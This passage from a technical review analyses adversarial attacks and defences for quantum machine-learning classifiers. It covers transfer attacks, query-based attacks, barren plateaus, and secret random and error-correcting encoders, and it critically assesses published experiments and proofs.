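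Jin and colleagues therefore didn't need to use a genetic algorithm. They ran no gradient attack for comparison, so their results can't show whether either model masks its gradients.

### Does averaging explain the difference?

In discussing hardware noise, Jin and colleagues say they believe the convolutional model is robust because convolution averages out noise. But averaging mainly reduces random changes, which partly cancel, as they did in the 100-pixel classifier. If a filter takes the plain average of nine pixels, moving each pixel up or down by 0.126 at random typically moves the average by 0.042, while an attacker who moves all nine up by 0.126 moves the average by the full 0.126.

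The PCA model should also benefit more from averaging than the convolutional one, because each of its two features is a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, while a convolutional filter combines only nine. When random noise is added to every pixel, linear PCA retains only about 5% of the noise's ℓ₂ length, and it can't lengthen any change, deliberate or random. If averaging over pixels protected the models, the PCA model should have been more robust than the convolutional one on the two-digit task.

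The hardware-noise results don't clearly support the explanation either. On two digits, simulated device noise lowered the PCA model's accuracy by 0.09 points, while the convolutional model lost more than 6 points on the real ion. The convolutional model did better only on three digits, losing less than a point while the PCA model lost 29. A real ion may be noisier than its simulation, so the two-digit comparison may put the convolutional model at a disadvantage.

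The size of the weights matters more than whether a circuit uses convolution. Berberich, Fink and colleagues (2023), in *Training robust and generalizable quantum models*, prove a limit on how fast the output of a re-uploading circuit can change:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖, with L = 2‖M‖ · Σ ‖wⱼ‖ · ‖Hⱼ‖

The vector wⱼ holds the weights of upload j, M is the measured quantity and Hⱼ describes the rotation. For an ordinary one-qubit rotation and measurement, the constants multiply to 1, and L is the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors. For one qubit with five uploads and a filter of nine equal weights, L = 5 × 1/3 ≈ 1.7 if each weight is 1/9, and L = 5 × 3 = 15 if each weight is 1. The circuit is the same in both cases, but the second may be nine times as sensitive. Jin and colleagues don't report their trained weights, so nobody can calculate this limit for either of their models.

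A defender can keep L small by adding a penalty for large weights during training. Berberich and colleagues did this for a toy problem with two features. Their most heavily penalised model, with L = 3.67, was less accurate than the unpenalised one on clean data but more accurate when the noise was large. The bound applies to every change to the input, however the attacker finds it, so unlike gradient masking it also restricts gradient-free attacks. But it can be too loose to be useful. Wendlinger and colleagues used the same penalty on their image classifiers and reduced the bound from 73 to 13.5 after 20 rounds of training. Even at 13.5, it guarantees that the output moves by less than 0.1 only when the change to the input is smaller than about 0.007.

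Jin and colleagues' own paper suggests another explanation for the difference. In the example design, each of the two output qubits reads nine values from the first grid, and each of those values comes from nine pixels. The prediction can therefore depend on at most 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 of the 784 pixels. The tested model's 90 trainable parameters fit this design, with five uploads per qubit in each of the two layers. When a genetic algorithm mutates pixels at random, most of its changes have no effect. An attacker could first use some queries to find the pixels that matter, then concentrate on them. If the tested model followed this design, it appeared robust partly because the attack was inefficient.

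### Whether the protection is quantum

Both models classify images by rotating qubits, so the use of a qubit cannot explain why one withstood the attack better. The models differ in their classical preprocessing, filter structure and number of parameters. The PCA model has 9 parameters for each task, and the convolutional model has 90 for two digits and 108 for three. Jin and colleagues blamed the PCA step for the fragility and removed it, but they also changed the filter structure and the number of parameters. A PCA model with 90 parameters or a convolutional model with 9 would have helped to separate the causes.

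Under attack, the convolutional model was 90% accurate in noise-free simulation and 88% accurate on the ion. The simulation runs quickly on an ordinary computer because each qubit's final state takes only a few 2 × 2 matrix multiplications to compute and, without entanglement, the work grows linearly with the number of qubits. A defender could use the simulation as a classical classifier and get the same protection without an ion trap.

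Jin and colleagues draw a classical convolutional network of similar size next to their own but report no results for it, so the two cannot be compared under the same attack. The nearest evidence from other work is mixed. GenAttack's MNIST target was a convolutional network, so convolution alone does not stop a genetic algorithm. However, Wendlinger and colleagues found that a small classical network with one convolutional layer kept relatively high accuracy under PGD, which they think may be due to its low number of parameters. If a small convolutional design does help, it can also help in a classical network.

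No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment. Other researchers have also proposed circuit designs as defences. *RobQuNNs* (2024) compares quantum convolutional layers with classical convolutional networks, though it designs the layers mainly to resist white-box attacks. *Differentiable Architecture Search for Adversarially Robust Quantum Computer Vision* (2026) uses an automated search to find a robust circuit and reports 90.52% accuracy against a "black-box" version of PGD. This was a transfer attack, because an external classical network generated the adversarial images. *QShield* (2026), which adds quantum circuits to a neural network, includes a gradient-free test, the one-pixel attack, which uses an evolutionary search to choose one pixel and its new colour. It can change only a tiny part of what Jin and colleagues' algorithm could.

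## Attacks carried over from classical to quantum classifiers

A transfer attack uses the gradients of a substitute model that the attacker owns, so hiding the target's gradients does not stop it. Hiding them does not stop an attack that works from labels either. A transfer attack can also be carried out without a quantum computer. Gradients take much more work to compute on quantum hardware than on a classical network, so the easiest way to attack a quantum classifier may be to attack a classical network trained for the same task and hope that both make the same mistakes.

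### Classical examples against a four-digit quantum classifier

Lu, Duan and Deng (2020), in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested classical attacks on a simulated quantum classifier. The classifier distinguished the handwritten digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 with about 92% accuracy, using amplitude encoding to load 16 × 16-pixel images into eight qubits.

They trained two substitutes, a convolutional network and a fully connected one, both about 99% accurate. They used MNIST itself as the training data, so the attack needed no queries, whereas Papernot and colleagues had trained theirs on labels the target assigned. They then attacked each substitute with FGSM and two iterative methods. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small FGSM steps, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries over part of the direction from earlier steps.

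| Substitute | Attack | Substitute's accuracy | Quantum classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | BIM | 0.07% | 66.4% |
| Convolutional | FGSM | 0.6% | 51.6% |
| Convolutional | MIM | 0.7% | 62.3% |
| Fully connected | BIM | 0.6% | 68.1% |
| Fully connected | FGSM | 1.0% | 56.8% |
| Fully connected | MIM | 0.8% | 59.9% |

The quantum classifier's accuracy fell by 24 to 40 percentage points. Lu and colleagues found this surprisingly high for such different models, though they suspected that examples transfer better between two classical networks. They did not test transfer between their two classical networks, so the table can't show how much of the resistance comes from the target being quantum.

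It's also unclear how much of the accuracy loss came from the adversarial design of the changes rather than their size. The FGSM attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. Over 256 pixels that can add up to an ℓ₂ distance of 4.8, while a digit drawn with 40 fully white pixels has an ℓ₂ length of only 6.3. Random pixel changes of that size might also have lowered the classifier's accuracy, but the paper only tests random noise on the qubits. The results also don't establish that FGSM is the best method for transfer. The paper gives the number of BIM steps as 50 in one place and ten in another, so the most BIM could have changed a pixel was either 0.5 or 0.1, compared with 0.3 for FGSM.

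Lu and colleagues also name ZOO among the black-box attacks they explored, but they report black-box results only for transfer attacks, so this early and widely cited study contains no gradient-free result.

### A benchmark with one-way transfer

*Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (Maxwell West and five co-authors, 2022) reports a larger comparison, again in simulation. It used all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. It also used the ship and truck images from CIFAR, and Celeb-A, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to decide whether a person has black hair. Amplitude encoding fitted the full-sized images into 10 qubits for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR and Celeb-A.

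The quantum circuits had 200, 500 or 1,000 layers and between 6,000 and 30,000 trainable parameters. The classical networks were more accurate on clean images and much larger, with about a million parameters in the convolutional network and ten million in a ResNet.

| Data | Convolutional | ResNet | Quantum, 200 layers | Quantum, 500 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
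| Fashion-MNIST | 93.2% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR, two classes | 94.4% | 84.0% | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Celeb-A, two classes | 81.6% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 78.0% |

West's team attacked 250 test images from each dataset with PGD, FGSM and AutoAttack, using a range of ℓ∞ budgets. Adversarial examples made on the convolutional network also fooled the ResNet, but the 200-layer quantum classifier kept what they call reasonable accuracy even at budgets above 0.2. In the other direction, examples made on the quantum classifier fooled both classical networks. The paper gives the accuracies under attack only as curves, so the exact gap is hard to state.

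These results are closer to those of Lu and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both, the attack almost destroyed the classical substitute's accuracy but reduced the quantum target's much less. The conclusions differ because one team emphasised the damage to the quantum target and the other emphasised the accuracy that remained. The benchmark adds a second classical network, which shows that the examples could transfer and that the quantum classifier resisted them better than another classical model did.

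### Different features or a simpler model?

West's team attribute the asymmetry to the features each model learns. When they plotted the changes PGD made to the images, attacks on the classical networks looked like fine-grained noise, while attacks on the quantum classifier often made changes that a person could understand. For example, PGD filled the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers, added sleeves to a T-shirt, and lightened or darkened someone's hair.

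On this account, an attack on a classical network disturbs fragile patterns that other classical networks share but a quantum classifier doesn't use. An attack on the quantum classifier changes what the picture shows, so it also fools classical networks. The team propose a category of "classically intractable" features, which classical networks don't learn and which an attacker with only classical substitute models could not target. They expect the protection to grow as quantum classifiers get larger.

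The observation about the images is convincing, but the word "intractable" is too strong for these circuits. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Amplitude encoding turns it into a single qubit with amplitudes in the ratio x₁ : x₂. After a trainable rotation θ, the expectation value is

E = [cos θ · (x₁² − x₂²) − 2 sin θ · x₁x₂] / (x₁² + x₂²)

The numerator contains only products of two pixels. The same holds for any number of qubits and layers, because the gates act linearly on the amplitudes and the measurement squares them. If the circuit loads the image once, as in the benchmark, each class score is

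E(x) = Σ Aᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ / ‖x‖²

where training determines the numbers Aᵢⱼ. More layers allow a wider choice of A, but they never add a term with three pixels. For a 28 × 28 image, A is a table of 784 × 784 numbers, which a laptop can store and multiply. Any feature these classifiers use is therefore available to a classical quadratic model. The benchmark shows only that two large classical networks did not settle on the same features.

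A picture with a million pixel values fits into 20 qubits, which ordinary computers can simulate, so a larger quantum computer isn't enough to produce features of ordinary images that classical computers can't compute. Producing those would need a different encoding or quantum data.

The model's simple form may also explain the readable perturbations. West's team note that adversarially trained classical networks also produce readable perturbations, so these perturbations are not a sign of quantum processing. The benchmark doesn't include a classical quadratic classifier trained on the same images and attacked with the same examples. That comparison would show whether the resistance came from the model's simplicity.

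Wendlinger and colleagues partly provided such a control by comparing amplitude-encoded and re-uploading circuits with a convolutional network on a small dataset designed to reveal which features each model used. They also built a classical "Fourier network", which imitates a quantum circuit by adding up sine waves with trainable frequencies. Adversarial examples transferred between quantum and classical models in both directions, and the Fourier network's behaviour fell somewhere between the two. The penalty on large weights that tightened their sensitivity bound also affected how well attacks transferred. It acts on the weights that a re-uploading circuit uses to load data, which amplitude encoding lacks. Their dataset was much simpler than photographs, so the study doesn't refute the benchmark, but it does show that one-way transfer is not a general property of quantum classifiers.

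In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, Dowling, West and Southwell (2024) also claim theoretical guarantees against "classically-armed adversaries" in certain scenarios. They prove that quantum classifiers resist weak perturbations of data from their training distribution. They also prove protection against local attacks, provided the circuit does not scramble its input too much, that is, spread local information over the whole system. For universal perturbations, where one change fools the model on many inputs, they offer evidence of protection if the circuit is sufficiently chaotic. The last two conditions are in tension, so a designer may have to choose between them. Query attacks such as HopSkipJump build a separate perturbation for each input rather than looking for a universal one.

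### When the substitute is quantum too

An attacker who has only a classical computer could still use a quantum classifier as a substitute by simulating it, as West's team did with all their quantum classifiers. Lu and colleagues had expected attacks built on a quantum substitute to transfer better than those built on a classical one, but left this for others to test.

In the benchmark by West's team, examples made on the 200-layer circuit also lowered the accuracy of an independently trained 500-layer circuit. The effect was weaker than between the two classical networks, even though the two circuits shared the same design and differed only in depth. The team still concluded that their quantum classifiers resist examples made on classical models but not those made on quantum ones. It is less clear how well attacks transfer between quantum circuits of different designs, which the team identifies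 as a question for later work.

Nowmi and colleagues describe two other results that support the same conclusion. In their review of earlier work, they cite universal perturbations that fooled several quantum classifiers at once. They also describe attackers who train a copy of a quantum classifier on its outputs for queries, and such a copy could serve as the substitute.

Their own experiments include an attack that depends on a quantum substitute, although it also alters the victim's training data. The attacker trains a quantum model with the same architecture as the victim's and uses a version of FGSM on it to find one small pattern, the trigger. The attacker then adds the trigger to some training images of a chosen class without changing their labels, so the victim's model learns to associate the trigger with that class. When the attacker altered 10% of the images of that class in MNIST,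 the trigger worked on 96% to 98% of inputs for amplitude-encoded models in noise-free simulation. For angle-encoded models, the figure varied from 10% to 77%, depending on the number of layers. This shows that a pattern found on one quantum model can work against another, but the victim had trained on the pattern, so the figures overstate how well it would transfer to a classifier trained on unaltered data.

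Adversarial training did little to close the gap. West's team trained 200-layer circuits on batches that were half clean and half adversarial, with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The training made almost no difference against examples from the convolutional network, which the circuits already resisted. It helped against examples made on the ordinary 200-layer circuit, but had a negligible effect against those made on the 500-layer one. As in the experiment on superconducting qubits, the team seems to have tested with examples made on other models, including the undefended version, instead of attacking each retrained circuit directly.

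West's team propose using one-way transfer to detect attacks, by running a classical and a quantum classifier side by side and raising an alarm when they disagree. On 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked Fashion-MNIST images, the convolutional network and the 500-layer circuit disagreed on 736 of the attacked images and 227 of the clean ones. At these rates, if one image in a hundred were an attack, a thousand images would produce about 225 false alarms and seven detected attacks. The team attribute the errors to the quantum classifier's low accuracy on clean images, which better circuits might improve. But an attacker with a quantum substitute could avoid the alarm by optimising an image against it and a classical substitute together, aiming for the same wrong label from both.

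### From a simulator to an IBM processor

All of these tests ran in simulation. A real processor is noisy, and its software rewrites the circuit to suit the hardware, either of which might spoil a computed change. Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) checked this on IBM's Fez processor in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*. They attacked a four-qubit circuit with 24 trainable parameters that separates normal network traffic from denial-of-service attacks. PCA reduced 78 measurements of each connection to four numbers, each of which set the angle of one qubit.

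The attack is transferred from a simulator to a quantum processor running the same model. The attacker knows the trained circuit, simulates it without noise, uses the simulation to compute the FGSM changes and sends the altered inputs to the processor. Ajmal and colleagues used 50 malicious samples that the simulated classifier had detected.

| Largest change to each angle | Success in simulation | Success on the processor | 95% interval on the processor |
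|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (9.5% of the range) | 30% | 28% | 17–42% |
| 0.50 (16% of the range) | 70% | 74% | 60–84% |

The processor classified all 50 unaltered samples correctly, so the attack caused the failures, not hardware errors. A sample of 50 could have missed a moderate difference between simulator and processor, but the hardware clearly did not block the attack. An attacker who knows the circuit therefore doesn't need to compute gradients on quantum hardware. This saves little work here, because the parameter-shift rule needs only eight expectation values for four features. It would save more for a circuit with hundreds of features, as long as the attacker could still simulate it.

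The attack changed the four angles directly. A real intruder would have to alter network traffic so that it produced the intended angles after PCA, and the study did not test that.

In simulation, Ajmal and colleagues also compared two versions of the circuit with similar accuracy but different decision margins, meaning the typical size of the expectation value whose sign gives the class. When each angle changed by at most 0.05, the version with a margin of 0.07 missed 48.9% of the attacks it had previously detected, while the version with a margin of 0.54 missed none. The second version missed 71.7% only when the limit was raised to 0.50. The two versions had been trained with different optimisers, so the margin may not be the only cause. Even so, a tenfold difference between two circuits of the same design is a reason not to read too much into any single comparison of a quantum model with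 a classical one.

With simulated depolarising noise of 5% after every gate, accuracy stayed about the same, but the margin fell from 0.54 to 0.06 and FGSM's success rate at a budget of 0.30 rose from 33.3% to 53.3%. The size of the noise's effect is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap slightly and each noise level used a separately trained model.

### Direct queries

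A classifier can resist transferred adversarial examples and still be easy to attack directly. White-box attacks quickly reduced the accuracy of the benchmark's 200-layer circuit, so adversarial examples existed within the same budgets, but attacks on the classical substitutes had not found them. Nowmi and colleagues likewise report that their amplitude-encoded classifiers collapsed under gradient attacks and that their quantum models were substantially more vulnerable to such attacks than a classical network. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the classical network received all the features while the quantum models received a version compressed by PCA. Their findings don't contradict the benchmark's transfer results, because they concern direct attacks.

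A gradient-free attacker queries the target directly, so the target's unusual features offer no protection. For instance, adversarial examples transferred from other models did little harm to Islam and Shihavuddin's quantum kernel, but the Square Attack defeated it almost completely.

The benchmark's AutoAttack runs also included the Square Attack. When West's team attacked the convolutional network, the Square Attack queried that network, and the quantum classifier received only the finished images. When they attacked the quantum classifier directly, its accuracy fell sharply, but they report only AutoAttack's overall result, so the Square Attack's contribution is unknown.

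For a circuit of this kind, an attacker who receives expectation values can do better than random search. Multiplying a score by the squared length of the image gives q(x) = ‖x‖²E(x), which is exactly quadratic in the pixels. The two-sided difference used by ZOO is therefore exact for any step size, so the attacker can use steps large enough for the differences to exceed the shot noise. For black pixels, the service would have to accept slightly negative brightness, or the attacker could instead fit the quadratic using three brighter values of the pixel.

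The intrusion detector is even easier to query. It has only four features, so someone who sees its scores can estimate every sign that FGSM uses from five queries. Ajmal and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is a meaningful part of a defence, because FGSM with a budget of 0.05 succeeded 24 times as often as random changes against the version with the narrow margin. But random changes are a poor stand-in for an attacker without gradients, who may be able to use the detector's scores to choose changes.

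## Secret random encodings and error-correcting encoders

A defender can also make the classifier public and keep only the encoding of the data secret. Gong, Yuan and colleagues (2024) propose two kinds of secret encoder in *Enhancing quantum adversarial robustness by randomized encodings*. One scrambles the quantum state with a random circuit, which they describe as masking the gradient information. The other is an error-correcting code, which repairs some of the damage an attacker does.

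### A secret circuit on either side of the attacker

The protocol has three parties, with the names customary in cryptography. Alice prepares a quantum state |ψ⟩ that holds the data, Bob runs the classifier, and Eve can alter the state on its way from Alice to Bob. Alice picks a circuit R at random from a codebook that she shares with Bob and applies it before sending the state. Bob applies the inverse circuit, R†, and then classifies. If Eve does nothing, the two circuits cancel and the accuracy stays the same. If Eve applies a circuit U, Bob's classifier receives

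R†UR|ψ⟩

Gong and colleagues assume that Alice is honest and that Eve knows the classifier but not R. Alice sends Bob a classical message that identifies the encoder, so Eve must not have both the message and the codebook. Gong and colleagues suggest that Alice and Bob agree on the codebook by quantum key distribution, which uses quantum signals to establish a shared secret.

Decoding randomises the direction of Eve's circuit but preserves its strength. A single qubit's state corresponds to a point on a sphere, and Eve's gate rotates the sphere about an axis she has chosen. Decoding turns this into a rotation by the same angle about a random axis. Ten qubits have 4¹⁰ − 1 independent directions, more than a million, and a change in a random direction hardly affects the classifier's output, just as random changes hardly moved the score of the 100-pixel classifier.

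Alice could draw R uniformly from all possible circuits, but a typical one takes exponentially many gates. Gong and colleagues need only a unitary 2-design, a smaller set of circuits that gives the same average as a uniform draw for any expression in which R and R† each appear at most twice. For one qubit, the 12 rotations that carry a regular tetrahedron onto itself are enough. For n qubits, an exact 2-design takes on the order of n² gates and an approximate one on the order of n. The gates can be single-qubit rotations and entangling gates between neighbours.

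### How flat the attacker's landscape becomes

Suppose Eve's circuit consists of adjustable gates exp(−iθA), set at first so that the whole circuit does nothing. She wants to know how the classifier's loss changes as she turns each θ. Gong and colleagues take the loss to be an expectation value and prove that its slope averages to zero over the encoders, with a variance of

Var(slope) ≤ 2 · Tr(A²) · Tr(ρH²) / (d² − 1), where d = 2ⁿ

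Here ρ is the input state, H is the classifier's measurement carried back through its gates, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a standard rotation gate Tr(A²) = d, and for a measurement with outcomes +1 and −1 the other trace is 1, so the variance is at most about 2/2ⁿ. The appendix to the 2022 preprint by Gong and colleagues gives the exact value, which for these gates includes an extra factor of 1 − E², where E is the classifier's score on the clean state. Eve therefore finds an even smaller slope when the classifier is confident.

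The table applies the bound. Its last column gives the number of shots needed to reduce the statistical error in one measured score to the size of the slope.

| Qubits | Typical slope, at most | Shots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 512 |
| 14 | 0.011 | 8,192 |
| 50 | 0.00000004 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |

At 10,000 shots a second, estimating a single slope would take about 1,800 years with 50 qubits, but a fraction of a second with ten, as in the superconducting experiment. The barren plateau is therefore no obstacle to estimating slopes on a circuit of that size.

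Gong and colleagues claim a safety margin that these figures don't support. They cite Liu and Wittek's result that a change of order 1/√d can fool a quantum classifier, and argue that the encoder protects the classifier because the gradient shrinks faster, as 1/d. For standard rotation gates, the variance of the gradient shrinks as 1/d, so the gradient itself shrinks as 1/√d, the same rate as the required change. Their faster rate would hold only if Tr(A²) stayed constant as the number of qubits grew.

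### Smaller encoders and the simulations

A cheaper encoder scrambles the qubits in separate blocks of m. Gong and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the variance is then at most of order

((2ᵐ + 1) / (2²ᵐ − 1))^(n/m) = (1 / (2ᵐ − 1))^(n/m)

For blocks of two qubits, this is 3^(−n/2), or 1/2,187 for 14 qubits, compared with 1/8,192 for the full encoder. For blocks of one qubit, it is 1, so the bound does not shrink. The number of gates grows only in proportion to n when the block size is fixed.

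One condition is more restrictive than Gong and colleagues suggest. Every term in Eve's gate has to act on every block through an operator whose trace is zero. A rotation of one qubit acts on the other blocks as the identity, whose trace is not zero, so it fails this condition. Suppose that the blocks are not entangled and that the classifier's answer depends only on the first block. If Eve rotates a qubit in that block, her typical slope is the same as in a two-qubit system, however many qubits the whole circuit has. The theorem could still be a good guide for classifiers that combine information from all the qubits.

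The simulations used such classifiers, on 4 to 14 qubits, to tell apart two phases of the cluster-Ising model of magnetism from its lowest-energy states. The classifiers had ten layers, and the encoder and Eve's circuit had four each. Gong and colleagues tried two loss functions, including one that the proof doesn't cover, and found that the variance of the slope fell exponentially with the number of qubits. It also fell rapidly with two-qubit blocks. However, they measured only slopes and ran no attack, so the simulations don't show how many adversarial examples the encoder stops. They left a hardware experiment to later work.

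On real hardware, the encoder would also introduce errors. *DyLoC* (2025), which proposes a different protective architecture, lists the scheme among defences that face a trade-off between security and utility. Gong and colleagues say that their encoders, unlike added noise, do not affect accuracy, but this holds only if the extra gates work perfectly. Razavi-Far and colleagues put typical qubit error rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. If encoding ten qubits took 100 gates and decoding them took another 100, all 200 gates would run without an error 13% of the time at the higher rate and 98% of the time at the lower one.

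### Score-based search on a barren plateau

An attacker who gives up on gradients and compares scores faces a similar difficulty. Arrasmith, Cerezo and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of barren plateaus on gradient-free optimization*, studied people who train quantum circuits, some of whom had hoped to escape barren plateaus by using methods without gradients. They show that score differences vanish along with the slopes. The difference between the scores at two settings is the slope added up along the line between them, so small slopes everywhere make a small difference. If the circuit has m parameters and the settings lie a distance L apart, then

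Var(score difference) ≤ m² · L² · (largest variance of a slope)

The bound applies to distant settings as well as close ones, and a similar bound covers two settings chosen independently at random. For 50 qubits, 100 parameters and L = 1, a typical difference is at most about 0.000004, which takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ shots to detect. For ten qubits the bound is about 20, which gives no information because two scores between −1 and +1 can differ by at most 2.

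Arrasmith and colleagues also tested three gradient-free methods on circuits of 5 to 11 qubits, with as many layers as qubits. The number of shots needed to start making progress grew exponentially for Powell's method, which searches along one line at a time, and even faster for Nelder–Mead, which moves a set of trial points. For the third method, COBYLA, the numbers were irregular but consistent with at least exponential growth. The survey *Investigating and Mitigating Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Circuits* (2024) describes follow-up work that connects barren plateaus with "narrow gorges", where the good settings lie in a steep, narrow valley that a search on the surrounding plain is unlikely to find.

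This is a good reason to expect trouble for ZOO, NES and the Square Attack, but the theorem doesn't apply directly to Eve's attack. Arrasmith and colleagues average over all settings of a circuit, so the two points they compare usually both lie in the flat region. Eve starts from a clean state that the classifier may score confidently, and large changes to that state can alter the score a great deal.

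### Masking or encryption?

The random encoder fits the definition of gradient masking because, for any given R, it doesn't move the decision boundary. If a circuit U′ fools the classifier on the original state, then RU′R† fools it on the encoded state, since R†(RU′R†)R = U′. Every adversarial example therefore still exists, at the same trace distance as before.

The methods that broke classical gradient-masking defences don't help Eve much. A substitute model is useless to her because she already has the classifier and still can't tell which way to perturb the input. Averaging the gradient over many random draws defeated the randomised defences of 2018, but here the average is zero because the gradients cancel across the encoders.

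A standard property of 2-designs suggests stronger protection than Gong and colleagues prove for the random encoder. Averaged over the encoders, any fixed circuit U acts as depolarising noise, which replaces the state with a completely random one with some probability. The following estimate is an inference from that property, not a result from their paper. If Eve rotates one encoded qubit by an angle φ, the average score falls from E to about E · cos²(φ/2), or about E · (1 − t²) if the rotation uses a trace distance t. With E = 0.4 and t = 0.1, the average score falls to 0.396. Without the encoder, Eve could have used the same trace distance in the classifier's weakest direction and lowered the score to about 0.21.

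The estimate holds whether or not Eve used gradients to choose U, as long as her choice doesn't depend on R. A large rotation can still wipe out the score and leave Bob guessing, but it can't steer him towards a label Eve chooses. Keeping R secret therefore protects Bob more than the barren plateau does. If Alice changes R for every copy of the state, Eve can't measure a gradient under a fixed encoder, so the gradient's size makes no difference. The plateau matters only if Alice reuses an encoder often enough for Eve to learn from Bob's answers.

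Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the defence depends heavily on keeping the encoder secret, because an attacker who knows it can decode the state, add an ordinary adversarial change and encode it again. They argue that learning an unknown encoder from encoded data generally takes exponentially many samples, and they suggest switching codebooks so that an attacker can't collect many samples from the same one. In recent work on trapped ions, Brügmann and colleagues question how well the details of a circuit stay secret on shared hardware, although part of their work assumes access that ordinary cloud users don't have.

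### An attacker who sees only labels

Neither Gong and colleagues nor Arrasmith and colleagues consider a decision-based attack on encoded states, so this part is also this report's own analysis. The Boundary Attack starts from a mislabelled state rather than in the flat region around the clean state. If the mislabelled state has a clearly negative score and the clean state a clearly positive one, the difference between their scores is large regardless of the number of qubits.

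To exploit this, Eve would need several kinds of access:

- Bob's label for each altered state she sends on.
- Many copies of the same input, all with the same encoder, because each label takes many shots and each shot destroys a copy.
- A starting state that Bob confidently mislabels. A random state would typically score close to zero, but a captured state from another class would do if Alice had used the same encoder for it.

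Eve could then send the captured state in some runs and the original in the rest. The score would be the weighted average of the two, so she could find the proportion at which the label changes without knowing anything about R. For scores of −0.4 and +0.4, she would have to replace half of the copies, which is a large change. Finding a smaller one requires a search through the encoded space, where the number of directions again makes the search slow. By the earlier estimate for the survey's quantum boundary attack, halving a perturbation takes roughly 3,500 queries for ten qubits and 4 × 10¹⁵ for 50, even under ideal conditions. The scores are also nearly equal close to the boundary, so each label needs more shots.

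Vanishing score differences therefore don't stop a decision-based attacker from finding the boundary, though high dimensions would make it hard to find a nearby adversarial example. On a small circuit, the main obstacle would be that Alice changes the encoder. With 1,000 shots per label, 3,500 queries would use 3.5 million copies of one input under one encoder.

### Encoders that correct errors

A quantum error-correcting code spreads one logical qubit over several physical qubits, so that a decoder can detect and undo damage to a few of them. Gong and colleagues consider codes that use n₀ physical qubits for each logical qubit and can repair any change to one of them. The smallest such code has n₀ = 5.

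Here they limit Eve to local attacks, which rotate individual qubits without entangling them, and they measure an attack by the fraction of qubits it changes. They first show how vulnerable an unprotected classifier is. For n qubits in random unentangled states and two equally common classes, their formula implies that at least half of all inputs can be made adversarial by changing at most a fraction √(ln 32 / n) of the qubits. This is about 19 qubits out of 100, or 59 out of 1,000. Real data are not random states, so these numbers only illustrate how the fraction shrinks as n grows.

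A code that corrects one error fails when Eve changes two physical qubits in the same logical qubit. If she changes a random fraction τ of the physical qubits, the expected fraction of damaged logical qubits is at most about n₀(n₀ − 1)τ², where n₀ is the number of physical qubits per logical qubit. With n₀ = 5 and τ = 1%, that is 0.2%. The bound shrinks with the square of τ, but for n₀ = 5 it is smaller than τ only when τ is below 1/20.

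Eve's changes are scattered randomly in this sense only if she doesn't know which physical qubits encode the same logical qubit. The simplest secret is a random shuffle of the physical qubits. Gong and colleagues warn that revealing the code can make the classifier more vulnerable, because Eve then faces a larger classifier with n × n₀ qubits. For the five-qubit code, the table gives estimates of how many physical qubits she must change to damage 19 or 59 logical qubits.

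| | 100 logical qubits | 1,000 logical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 19 of 100 | 59 of 1,000 |
| Code with secret grouping | about 82 of 500 | about 420 of 5,000 |
| Code with known grouping | 38 of 500 | 118 of 5,000 |

If Eve knows the grouping, she changes two qubits in each group she wants to damage. This doubles the number of qubits she must change but lowers the fraction, from 19% to 7.6% in the smaller system. By this measure, even a secret grouping doesn't help with 100 logical qubits, because she must change 16% of the qubits, which is still less than 19%. It does help with 1,000, where the fraction rises from 5.9% to 8.4%. The estimate for a secret grouping favours Eve, because it assumes that damaging any 19 or 59 logical qubits would be enough.

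The formal guarantee uses quantum differential privacy, which limits the ratio by which any outcome's probability can change when the input changes by a given amount. The classifier must already satisfy such a limit, and a small amount of noise can ensure that it does. With the code, a randomly chosen change to a fraction τ of the physical qubits counts as a change of n₀(n₀ − 1)τ²/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. For n₀ = 5 and δ = 0.1 this is 200τ², so the code improves the guarantee only if Eve changes fewer than one physical qubit in 200.

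A defender can strengthen the protection by encoding each physical qubit again, and Gong and colleagues prove that the number of levels of encoding needed grows only as log log n. The growth is slow because each level roughly squares the fraction of damaged qubits. Two levels of the five-qubit code use 25 physical qubits per logical qubit. If the total failure probability is still 0.1, the two levels reduce a change of 0.1% to 0.0064%. Encoding and correction also require extra gates, and random codes of the kind the paper mentions take on the order of n log n gates to encode.

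Unlike the random circuit, the code removes part of the perturbation, so its protection doesn't depend on how Eve found the perturbation. The survey by Razavi-Far and colleagues is right that error correction can stop a perturbation outright, at least for a few scattered errors. The guarantee doesn't cover a slight rotation of every qubit, though, because it limits the number of qubits that change, however small the change. The code would probably help in that case too, because a rotation by 0.1 radians acts roughly like an error with probability 0.25%, which the code would often correct.

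### Changes made before the encoding

Both encoders protect the state only after Alice has encoded it. Suppose that an attacker changes the classical input from x to x′ before Alice prepares the state. Alice then encodes |ψ(x′)⟩, and Bob's decoding gives

R†R|ψ(x′)⟩ = |ψ(x′)⟩

The classifier receives exactly the altered input. An error-correcting code also passes it on, because |ψ(x′)⟩ is a valid logical state and the decoder detects no error. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because Gong and colleagues state that Alice sends correctly encoded data and that Eve acts only while the encoded state is in transit, or in place of worst-case noise on a state waiting for classification.

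A customer who submits numbers to a cloud service is in Alice's position, not Eve's. The random circuit cancels out before the classifier produces a score, so the score depends on x just as it would without the defence. The customer can still compute or estimate the same gradients, transfer the same adversarial examples from a substitute model, and run HopSkipJump with the same number of queries.

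## Depolarising noise and robustness certificates

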